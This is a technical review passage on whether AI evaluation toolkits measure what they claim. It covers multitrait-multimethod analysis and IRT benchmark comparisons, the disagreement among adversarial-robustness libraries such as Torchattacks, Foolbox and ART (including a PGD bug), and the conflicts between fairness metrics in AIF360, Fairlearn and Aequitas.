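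Here $P_p$ is the AI model's level of the property, $T_t$ is its tendency to do well on that tool regardless of the property, and $\varepsilon_{pt}$ is error. The loadings $\lambda_{pt}$ and $\mu_{pt}$ are the strengths of the property's influence and the tool's influence, respectively. Properties may correlate with one another, and so may tool effects. If two toolkits measured the same three properties well, the $\lambda$s would be large and the $\mu$s small.

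The invented matrix is too small for this analysis. It contains 15 correlations, but the model has 16 unknowns: 12 loadings, three correlations among the properties and one between the tools. The model still can't be estimated if the property loadings are assumed equal to one another, and the tool loadings likewise, because the correlation shared by all the measures could come from either the properties or the tools.

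Larger studies have problems too. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the fitting procedure often fails to settle on an answer or returns an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even with data simulated to suit the model. Many analysts therefore use simpler versions of the model, which may assume that method effects are unrelated, leave out the factor for one method, or represent method effects as correlations between error terms. These are easier to fit, but their assumptions can determine the result. In the invented example, assuming unrelated tool effects would attribute all of the general part to the properties, raising their share from 5% to 30%. According to Marsh and colleagues, even experts don't agree on which version to use.

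Marsh and colleagues propose extending the 1959 method while keeping its original comparisons. First they estimate each trait-method combination from several questionnaire items, where available, so that random error doesn't lower the correlations. They then calculate a standard error for each comparison, so that it can be tested statistically instead of judged by eye. They also treat traits and methods as equally important, since what counts as a method in one study may be the subject of another.

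One demonstration uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits include self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject) and extrinsic motivation, and school subjects stand in for measurement methods. Self-concept in maths correlated at 0.51 with self-concept in physics, which is 0.31 higher than its correlation with extrinsic motivation in physics and 0.16 higher than its correlation with extrinsic motivation in maths. Across all traits and subjects, correlations between measures of the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits within one subject.

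The 0.16 supports treating self-concept as a general trait, but counts equally against treating attitudes to maths as a unit. The interpretation of AI test results also depends on which property one wants to measure. Refusals get in the way of measuring a model's knowledge of hazardous subjects, but they are what a test of caution is meant to detect. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model's score reflects both what it knows and what it is willing to answer.

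Evaluators of AI models could fairly easily adopt the standard errors and the even-handed view of methods. The full analysis is less practical because it estimated 300 correlations among 25 hidden factors, which is reasonable with 18,000 students but not with 50 language models.

### Does one shared trait predict as well as two?

Another approach uses answers to individual questions instead of total scores. Item response theory (IRT) predicts each answer from a hidden trait of the test-taker and features of the question. Desai and colleagues use its simplest form, in which the probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly is

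$$P(Y_{mi} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

The trait $\theta_m$ describes the model and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Desai and colleagues compare two benchmarks by fitting this formula twice, once with a single $\theta_m$ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. For example, model X might answer 80% of items correctly on one benchmark and 30% on another with equally difficult items, while model Y does the reverse. The single-trait version predicts about 55% for both models on both benchmarks, whereas the version with separate traits can reproduce the actual scores. If X instead scored 80% on both benchmarks and Y scored 30% on both, a second trait would not improve the fit.

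The version with two traits has more freedom, so it will tend to fit the data better even when the second trait is only capturing noise. Desai and colleagues therefore hide 20% of the answers, fit both versions to the rest and compare their predictions for the hidden answers. They score predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The test statistic is

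$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{two traits}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{one trait}}$$

A value near zero means one trait predicts the answers about as well as two, while a clearly positive value means the benchmarks rank models differently enough to need separate traits. Desai and colleagues also cut the larger benchmark to the size of the smaller one and average over ten random choices of hidden answers. If one benchmark is harder than the other, that doesn't count as disagreement, because the difficulties $b_i$ account for it. By this test, safety benchmarks with the same label had less in common than capability benchmarks that shared a label.

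A value near zero doesn't prove that the property is shared, though, because general ability or a shared answer format could also make one trait sufficient. The formula assumes that having more of a trait always improves results, so it can't represent two benchmarks where models that do better on one do worse on the other. Desai and colleagues had to reverse the scoring of their privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks. The formula also assumes that all the items in a benchmark reflect one trait, which would be wrong for a composite like the Apgar score. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a poor result as grounds for examining a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid.

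The number of answers can give a false impression of precision. Fifty-three models answering 1,000 questions produce 53,000 answers, but the sample still contains only 53 models. Desai and colleagues calculated their intervals for $\Delta$AUC by resampling items, so the intervals don't show how much the result depends on which models they tested.

### What changes when the test-takers are AI models

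There are far fewer models than people to test, so correlations across models are less precise. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. A typical correlation between two scores was 0.68 across the models, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.80. Across the people, the interval for the same two scores was about 0.01 wide.

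If the observed correlations exactly matched those in the invented matrix, standard formulas imply that the difference between 0.60 and 0.30 would need about 45 models to reach significance at the 5% level. The difference between 0.30 and 0.25 would need more than 1,100. A realistic panel could therefore show that the tool matters more than the property, but not whether the property matters at all. Averaging over several entries of the same kind would help somewhat.

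These calculations treat the models as independent, but developers release models in families that share training data and methods, and members of a family tend to behave alike. If 20 models came from four families of near-copies, they would provide only four independent results, and two unrelated tools would rank the four families in the same order one time in 24. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models come from 31 families, account for this by resampling whole families when they calculate intervals for their rank correlations. When they split the models in half by release date, eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth kept its direction, but its interval no longer excluded zero.

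General ability is a further complication, because it can make almost any two scores correlate. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers apply ordinary factor models to benchmark results, the "capabilities" they extract often stand in for model size. Suppose two safety scores each correlate at 0.7 with general ability and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate at $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. If the observed correlation is 0.60, the part left after adjusting for ability is

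$$\frac{0.60 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.22$$

Desai and colleagues did not make such an adjustment when they compared benchmarks with different labels, but they suggest that future studies could remove the main dimension along which all the benchmarks vary. Kearns instead uses a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. Both approaches need care because more capable models may be more robust, in which case removing everything that correlates with ability would remove part of what a robustness tool should measure.

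Language models can also have strong habits that have nothing to do with the content of a question. The personality questionnaire contains pairs of opposed statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first kind and disagrees with the second, while someone who simply prefers high numbers agrees with both. If $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance due to the trait and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance due to this response bias, the covariance between average answers to the two kinds of statement is

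$$\text{Cov} = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The correlation is negative if the trait dominates and positive if response bias does. Across the five traits on the questionnaire, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for language models. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every statement. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Larger models and proprietary models showed somewhat less response bias.

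Response habits affect the correction for attenuation, which depends on reliability. A model that always chooses high numbers will answer similarly worded items consistently, so the questionnaire will look reliable even if it measures no trait. The questionnaire should therefore include items on which the habit and the trait would lead to opposite answers. Likewise, if every prompt in a safety test is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so the test should also include harmless prompts that a good model would answer.

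### What a crossed study of toolkits would require

In a fully crossed study, every tool measures every property on the same models. No such study appears to have been published for robustness, fairness and explainability toolkits, partly because most of them specialise. Foolbox tests robustness and Fairlearn computes fairness metrics, so changing the property also means changing the tool. A matrix built from such toolkits has no entries for different properties measured with the same tool, and those entries revealed the problem in the invented example. Benchmarks are not much better suited to a crossed study. Desai and colleagues note that benchmark developers don't vary the methods systematically, and for that reason adapted the 1959 comparisons instead of filling in a complete matrix.

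Some recent work on language models borrows the name or part of the design of Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents an MTMM matrix of nine metrics, such as how far a model's answers shift when someone rewords the question. But each metric belongs to only one trait, and each method appears with only one trait, so the matrix classifies the metrics and can't separate a trait from a method in the way Campbell and Fiske intended.

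*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) contains a crossed matrix for two programs that build psychological profiles from text. The correlations for the same trait average 0.06, and those for different traits are similarly low. Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, this counts against the programs measuring the same traits, since they agree no better about the same trait than about different ones. The paper interprets the low correlations as a sign that neither program confuses distinct traits, but two sets of random numbers would produce a similar matrix.

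In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten language models rate the same words on scales such as the age at which people learn them. Because every model rated every word, the analysis could separate the differences between words that all the models shared, a model's general tendency to give high ratings, and a model's departures from both on particular words. These departures explained 16.9% of the variance on average. If the models had rated different words, a model that tended to give high ratings would have been hard to distinguish from one that happened to get words deserving them. Similarly, when toolkits test different models, a toolkit that tends to give high scores is hard to distinguish from one that happened to test models deserving them.

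A crossed study of AI toolkits would probably have to define methods more narrowly than whole packages. For example, it could measure robustness, fairness and refusal through multiple-choice questions, through free text scored by a judge, and through tasks for AI agents. The nine resulting scores would give 36 correlations, more than the 24 unknowns in the direct factor model, so the model could be tested, though it might still fail to fit. Each score would need its own reliability estimate, and the panel would need at least about 45 models from largely unrelated families. Explainability is harder to include because methods such as SHAP and LIME produce explanations rather than scores.

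Campbell and Fiske advise making the methods as different as possible and including at least two traits that should be unrelated. They consider agreement between two clearly distinct methods sufficient for convergence. Discriminant validity is always incomplete, because a study can distinguish a trait only from the other traits it includes. For AI models, one of the traits should be general ability, measured by the same methods as the rest. Without it, a study might show that robustness differs from fairness but couldn't rule out that its robustness scores mostly measure general ability.

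## How often do robustness toolkits disagree on the same model?

Robustness toolkits for image classifiers usually agree when they run the same simple attack. They disagree more when the attack has many settings or the model has an unusual defence, and some of the disagreement comes from programming errors. No study seems to have counted how often whole toolkits reach different verdicts across a panel of models. But several have compared versions of one attack on the same model, which makes it easier to see why the results differ.

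### Adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

Robustness toolkits search for adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that cause a model to make errors. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, has 3,072 of them. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of amounts to add to these numbers, and a norm measures its size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any number, $\ell_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, $\ell_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, and $\ell_0$ is how many numbers change. A common limit is an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

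Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model $f$ classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$. Toolkits estimate robust accuracy as the share of images on which their attacks fail.

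### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves the model is not robust on that image. Anyone can verify the success by checking that the perturbation is within the limit and that the model's answer is wrong, whereas a language-model scanner needs a judge. A failed attack proves much less, because the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. The reported accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. If two tools test the same images with the same norm and limit, the lower figure is closer to the truth, as long as its successes are valid.

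RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows how a better attack can change a ranking. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, one model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a rival had 73.71%. An attack adapted to the first model's architecture cut its robust accuracy to 73.10%, which put it behind the rival. With a pass threshold of 75%, the model would also have gone from passing to failing.

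Suppose tools A and B each attack the same 1,000 correctly classified images, with the same norm and limit:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 240 | 180 | 420 |
| A fails | 60 | 520 | 580 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Tool A reports a robust accuracy of 58% and tool B reports 70% on the same 1,000 images. Tool A found successful attacks on 420 images, and tool B found them on 60 that tool A missed, so robust accuracy is at most 52%. Averaging the two reported figures would give 64%, which is too high because tool A's attacks alone limit it to 58%.

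This calculation needs the results for each image. With only the totals, we would know only that the tools had together defeated between 420 and 720 images, which would put the bound between 28% and 58%. SecML-Torch, a robustness toolkit, has modules that run several attacks and keep the worst result for each image. Release decisions often involve tests that can err in both directions, so they may need rules other than keeping the worst result.

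The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerable images both tools missed. Tool A defeated 240 of the 300 images that tool B defeated, or 80%. If tool A's 420 images were also 80% of all vulnerable images, the total would be 420/0.8 = 525, including 45 that neither tool found. The true total is probably higher, because images that are easy for one tool tend to be easy for the other.

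### The same attack in different libraries

*Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*, Kim's documentation of the Torchattacks library, compares the Torchattacks, Foolbox and ART versions of four attacks on three networks, using the first 50 images of CIFAR-10. All three libraries gave the same robust accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of attack and network. These included every test of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image in a single step, and of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps.

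The other two involved the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation without a fixed limit on its size. On one network, robust accuracy was 14% with Torchattacks, 24% with ART and 32% with Foolbox. The average $\ell_2$ sizes of the perturbations were 0.61, 0.70 and 0.41, respectively. Torchattacks defeated more images than ART with smaller changes on average. It also defeated more images than Foolbox, but that may be only because it made larger changes, so those two figures don't measure robust accuracy at the same limit.

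In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison, testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. The implementations came from six libraries and the attack inventors' own code. Five of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They used all the CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet, and left out some of the weaker implementations on ImageNet to save time.

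Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which produce a prediction, and backward passes, which compute the gradients used to change the image. AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts the passes and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress.

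Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, while others only search within a fixed size limit. AttackBench runs the fixed-limit attacks repeatedly, halving the limit after a success and doubling it after a failure until it has a range to narrow down. It allows ten such runs, which share the 2,000 passes.

The resulting optimality score rates the attack, not the network. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found, which gives an imaginary "best attack". It then plots robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ for both the best attack and the one under test, and compares the areas under the curves:

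$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the network's accuracy on unperturbed images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the perturbation limit at which the best attack defeats every image, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas for the tested attack and the best attack. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations have sizes 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 8 and $A^*$ is the average size, 5. Another attack finds perturbations of sizes 4, 4 and 8 for the first three images and fails on the fourth, which also counts as 8. Its average is 6, so it scores $(8-6)/(8-5)$, or 67%. An attack's final score is its average over the networks.

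The largest gap that Cinà and colleagues highlight involves Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_1$ norm, the inventors' code scored 90.9% and ART's version scored 26%. On the network with the widest gap (97% against 3%), ART's version still succeeded on 94% of the images but needed much larger perturbations, so these scores can't be read as robust accuracies.

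They trace the gap to a default setting. ART restarts the attack from five random points, while the inventors' code starts from one. The extra restarts use up passes at each limit, so the attack reaches the cap of 2,000 before it has tried small limits. The 26% is therefore partly a product of AttackBench's rules, since extra restarts should help the attack or make no difference at a single limit with no cap on passes. The two programs may also be different attacks, because AttackBench lists the inventors' $\ell_1$ version separately, with its own paper. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) later credited the 90.9% to a library called AdvLib, but AdvLib's scores on the five networks average about 81%.

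An attack's original implementation isn't always the best one. On ImageNet with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, one attack's original code scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. The two versions maximise different loss functions.

Batch size can also matter. When Torchattacks' APGD received images in batches of 128, it made one forward pass per image and stopped. Its "success" rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, apparently just the images the network already misclassified. When it received one image at a time, its success rate was 98.5%. By the formula, an attack that does nothing should score about 0, but the published score for the failed runs on that network is 66%. The scores of attacks that rarely succeed may therefore be misleading.

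The results for FGSM and PGD show how much the number of settings matters. The table gives their optimality scores on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, in percent:

| Attack and library | Undefended network | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | k-winners-take-all | Training with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, each of five libraries | 56.2 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 60.3 |
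| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 |
| PGD, Foolbox | 95.4 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 76.0 | 94.6 |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 88.6 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 97.8 |
| PGD, DeepRobust | 86.0 | 94.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 97.9 |
| PGD, ART | 77.4 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 96.8 |

FGSM has almost nothing to configure, and its scores are identical in all five libraries that offer it. PGD's scores differ by 19.5 points on the undefended network but by only 1.6 on the one with a certified defence. ART's version is the weakest on the undefended network and the strongest on two others. Kendall's W for the five rankings of the libraries is 0.14, slightly below the 0.2 that unrelated rankings would average, so the rankings give no sign that one library's PGD is generally stronger. Cinà and colleagues used each library's default settings, which may account for much of the variation.

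No attack reached 100% in any norm. Even the best one missed some of the smallest perturbations that others found, which is a reason to combine attacks image by image.

### A flaw in the PGD attack of four libraries

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) found a bug in how four widely used libraries implemented PGD, an attack that changes an image step by step to increase the model's error while keeping the total change within a set limit. The libraries returned the image from the last step, even if the model classified that one correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. For example, a network might mistake a cat for a dog at step 6 and recognise the cat again at step 10. The toolkit would then record the attack as a failure, even though it had succeeded at step 6, and report a robust accuracy that was too high.

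The affected versions were CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Pintor and colleagues think earlier versions probably had the same problem. If so, the matching PGD results in Kim's comparison are weaker evidence than they look, because all three libraries could have discarded the same successes, which psychometricians would call a method effect.

The error matters little when the attack improves steadily, since the last step is then the best one. Pintor and colleagues found no discarded successes when they tested an undefended network and one trained to resist attacks. But when they repeated the original tests of two other defences, PGD had discarded a success on 23% of the images for one and 33% for the other. In slides on the same project, Pintor (2021) reports that fixing the code alone lowered one defence's robust accuracy from 58% to 36%.

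This flaw is simple to fix by keeping the best perturbation instead of the last. The solver in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Source code for rai_toolbox.perturbations.solvers* does so by default. AttackBench's wrapper does too, so the flaw can't explain the gap between the two versions of APGD in AttackBench's results. Torchattacks had not made this change by July 2026, when the PGD function in its documentation still returned the last perturbation. Foolbox's documentation lists no option to keep the best perturbation, though its code might do so anyway. It is unclear whether ART and CleverHans have fixed the problem.

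### Disagreement on models with unusual defences

Some defences make a model look robust by hiding the information that attacks use to find errors. Pintor and colleagues tested seven published defences on 100 images each. They repeated the original tests, ran APGD with two different measures of error, and then corrected whatever faults they had found in the original tests. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

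| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of perturbed images | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

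With a pass mark of 50%, five of the seven defences would pass the original test and none would pass the corrected one. The two versions of APGD would lead to different verdicts on two defences. Their results differ most on defensive distillation, 99% against 0%. This defence pushes the network's output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, vanishes. The logit ratio avoids this problem because it uses the raw scores from which the network calculates its probabilities. But cross-entropy worked much better on the detector.

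These rates are a poor guide to models in general, because Pintor and colleagues deliberately chose defences whose original tests they knew or suspected to be faulty. They also ran both versions of APGD on six more recent defences, and the results never differed by more than 5 points. But both versions had probably overestimated robustness, because when the researchers removed the limit on the perturbation's size, the attack still failed on at least two of ten images for every defence. Without a limit, the attack could in principle replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so a successful perturbation must exist. A test that shows none of these symptoms may still miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find.

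### Different definitions of robustness

Two tools can also disagree because they measure different things. Foolbox measures the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, for example, while another tool might measure accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit. Suppose half of model X's images need a perturbation of size 1 to be misclassified and the other half need one of size 9, while all of model Y's need one of size 4. Model X is more robust by average perturbation size (5 against 4), but model Y is more robust by accuracy at a limit of 3 (100% against 50%). Both results are correct, and combining the tools' attacks would not remove the disagreement.

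The choice of norm is a difference of the same kind. For an image with $d$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 therefore allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74, which is more than an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 allows. But the $\ell_2$ limit allows a single colour value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. Resistance to one set of perturbations therefore does not guarantee resistance to the other.

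There is little evidence here on how closely robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ norm correlates with robust accuracy under the $\ell_2$ norm. In Kim's comparison, PGD gave the three networks robust accuracies of 0%, 44% and 58% with the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0%, 68% and 70% with the $\ell_2$ norm. The order is the same, but the undefended network was bound to come last, and the gap between the other two shrank from seven images to one. A useful estimate of the correlation would need many more networks, preferably all defended, because undefended ones would inflate it.

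Tests of natural corruptions, such as fog, blur and image noise, involve no attacker and usually report average accuracy over several types and strengths of corruption, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst case. If a model recognises 95 of 100 corrupted versions of a photograph, its average accuracy is 95%, but an attacker who could choose the version would always defeat it. Neither AttackBench nor Pintor and colleagues tested natural corruptions, so their results don't show whether robustness to them correlates with adversarial robustness.

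Certification tools give a lower bound on robust accuracy. They try to prove that no perturbation within the limit can change the model's answer, and they report the share of images for which they succeed. The true figure may be higher because the model can be robust on an image even if the tool can't prove it. Suppose such a tool certifies 400 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example, or 40%, with the same norm and limit. This is consistent with the upper bounds of 58% and 70% from tools A and B, and together the three tools place the true figure between 40% and 52%. They would contradict one another only if an attack succeeded on a certified image, which would mean at least one tool had a bug.

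## How often do fairness toolkits disagree on the same model?

*Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) applied 26 fairness metrics to classifiers trained on seven datasets. Based on its published verdicts, two metrics picked at random would contradict each other about the same model 47% of the time. Some of this conflict is unavoidable because certain definitions of fairness can't mathematically all hold at once. The rest comes from metrics that have similar names but different formulas, and from thresholds that suit one metric but not another.

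### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a model shortlists job applicants from two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted (true positives, TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted (false positives, FP) | 100 | 160 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 640 |

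These counts give four rates for each group:

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates, so qualified applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups, and so do unqualified applicants. Predictive parity requires equal precision, which means the same share of shortlisted applicants is qualified in each group. This model satisfies equalized odds exactly and fails the other two.

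### Why the definitions conflict

The model can't be repaired to satisfy all three. Let $p$ be a group's base rate (the share who are qualified), $T$ its true positive rate and $F$ its false positive rate. Its selection rate is

$$s = pT + (1-p)F$$

If $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by $(p_A - p_B)(T - F)$, which here is $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if $T = F$, which would mean the model is equally likely to shortlist qualified and unqualified applicants.

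For predictive parity, write precision as $v = pT/s$ and solve for the false positive rate:

$$F = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot T$$

To give group B a precision of 0.8 while keeping its true positive rate at 0.8, the model would need a false positive rate of $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.05$, which means shortlisting 40 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 160. An unqualified applicant would then have a 20% chance of being shortlisted in group A and a 5% chance in group B, which violates equalized odds.

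Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. As long as a model selects some of the right people and some of the wrong ones in each group, it can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity only if the base rates are equal. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for risk scores. They consider three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are in fact positive. The average score of positive people, $x$, should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of negative people, $y$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

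$$p = px + (1-p)y, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

Two groups with different base rates can have the same $x$ and $y$ only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which means perfect prediction.

The theorems rule out exact equality, but toolkits usually allow some tolerance. If the base rates were 50% and 45% and the error rates stayed as above, the two groups would have precision of 0.80 and 0.77 and selection rates of 0.50 and 0.47. A rule that accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 would pass the model on all three definitions. How often the conflict affects verdicts therefore depends on how far apart the base rates are.

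### Similar names for different formulas

Suppose a second model treats group A exactly as the first did but is worse at judging group B. It shortlists 144 of the 200 qualified applicants and 256 of the 800 unqualified ones. Compared with group A, the false positive rate is 0.12 higher (0.32 against 0.20) and the true positive rate is 0.08 lower (0.72 against 0.80). The toolkits summarise these two gaps as follows:

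| Toolkit | Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Average odds difference | (0.12 − 0.08) / 2 | 0.02 |
| AIF360 | Average absolute odds difference | (0.12 + 0.08) / 2 | 0.10 |
| AIF360 | Equalized odds difference | Larger absolute gap | 0.12 |
| Fairlearn | Equalized odds difference, default | Larger absolute gap | 0.12 |
| Fairlearn | Equalized odds difference, "mean" option | (0.12 + 0.08) / 2 | 0.10 |
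| Aequitas | False positive rate ratio | 0.32 / 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Aequitas | False negative rate ratio | 0.28 / 0.20 | 1.40 |

With a limit of 0.1, the model would pass on the first row and fail on the third. AIF360 provides both formulas, so its users can get either result without changing toolkits. Fairlearn's current documentation lists the larger gap as the default and the mean of the two as an alternative. Neither option lets a positive gap cancel a negative one.

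When someone proposed adding an average to Fairlearn, one reviewer pointed out in the public discussion, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, that gaps with opposite signs cancel in AIF360's version. Another was "very surprised" that AIF360 would allow it. AIF360 describes the signed average as a relaxed version of equalized odds and states that a value of 0 indicates equality. This isn't always true, since gaps of +0.30 and −0.30 also average to 0. A user objected to the description in April 2024, according to AIF360's *Issues* page. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* also uses the signed average and treats values between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable.

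If half of each group were qualified, the signed average would equal the difference in selection rates. It therefore shows whether a model tends to select one group more after adjusting for base rates, which is closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. The second model has almost no such tendency, but it makes both false positives and false negatives more often for group B.

One name can also refer to two different comparisons. AIF360's "statistical parity difference" compares selection rates. In a sample audit by Aequitas, "statistical parity" compares each group's share of all the people selected, and "impact parity" compares selection rates. The audit covers 5,819 men and 1,395 women, so a model that selected the same percentage of each would pass on impact parity but fail on statistical parity, because it would select about four times as many men.

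With more than two groups, toolkits also differ in which groups they compare. Suppose three groups have equal numbers of qualified applicants, and a model shortlists 90% of them in the first group, 80% in the second and 60% in the third. Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest, which gives 0.30. OxonFair (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines "difference" as the average absolute gap between groups, which is 0.20 if each pair counts once. AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, and the user chooses which groups are privileged. If the first group is privileged and the user pools the other two, the difference is −0.20. If the second is privileged instead, it is −0.05, which would pass.

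Aequitas offers a similar choice. According to its documentation on the Python Package Index, the user can name the reference group, or the software can use the largest group or the one with the lowest value of the metric. If the false positive rates are 0.20 for the largest group and 0.17 and 0.24 for the others, the ratios to the largest group are 0.85 and 1.20, both within the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.25. If the reference is instead the group with the lowest rate, the group with a rate of 0.24 has a ratio of 1.41, which is outside those limits.

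These settings are easy to overlook. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched eleven practitioners use AIF360 and Fairlearn for the first time and surveyed others. They found that practitioners sometimes misused the toolkits, largely because their organisations gave them too little time for fairness work.

### The 2021 comparison of 30 metrics

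Majumder and colleagues ran an early systematic test of how often fairness metrics conflict. They took the definitions of 30 metrics from AIF360, so the study compares metrics, not separate implementations of them. Sixteen of the metrics also appear in the toolkit Fairkit-learn, and seven appear in Fairlearn. Four of the 30 describe a dataset, and the other 26 describe a classifier's decisions.

The researchers trained logistic regression models on seven datasets and repeated the process 25 times with different splits of the data. They then applied the thresholds that they attribute to AIF360. A metric whose ideal value is 0 gives a verdict of "fair" between −0.1 and 0.1, and a metric whose ideal value is 1 does so between 0.8 and 1.2. If $k$ of 26 metrics give the verdict "unfair", the share of pairs that conflict is $k(26-k)/325$. The published verdicts give:

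| Dataset | "Unfair" verdicts, out of 26 | Pairs of metrics in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 15 | 51% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 14 | 52% |
| German credit | 11 | 51% |
| Heart disease | 17 | 47% |
| Bank marketing | 13 | 52% |
| Student grades | 6 | 37% |
| Titanic survival | 20 | 37% |

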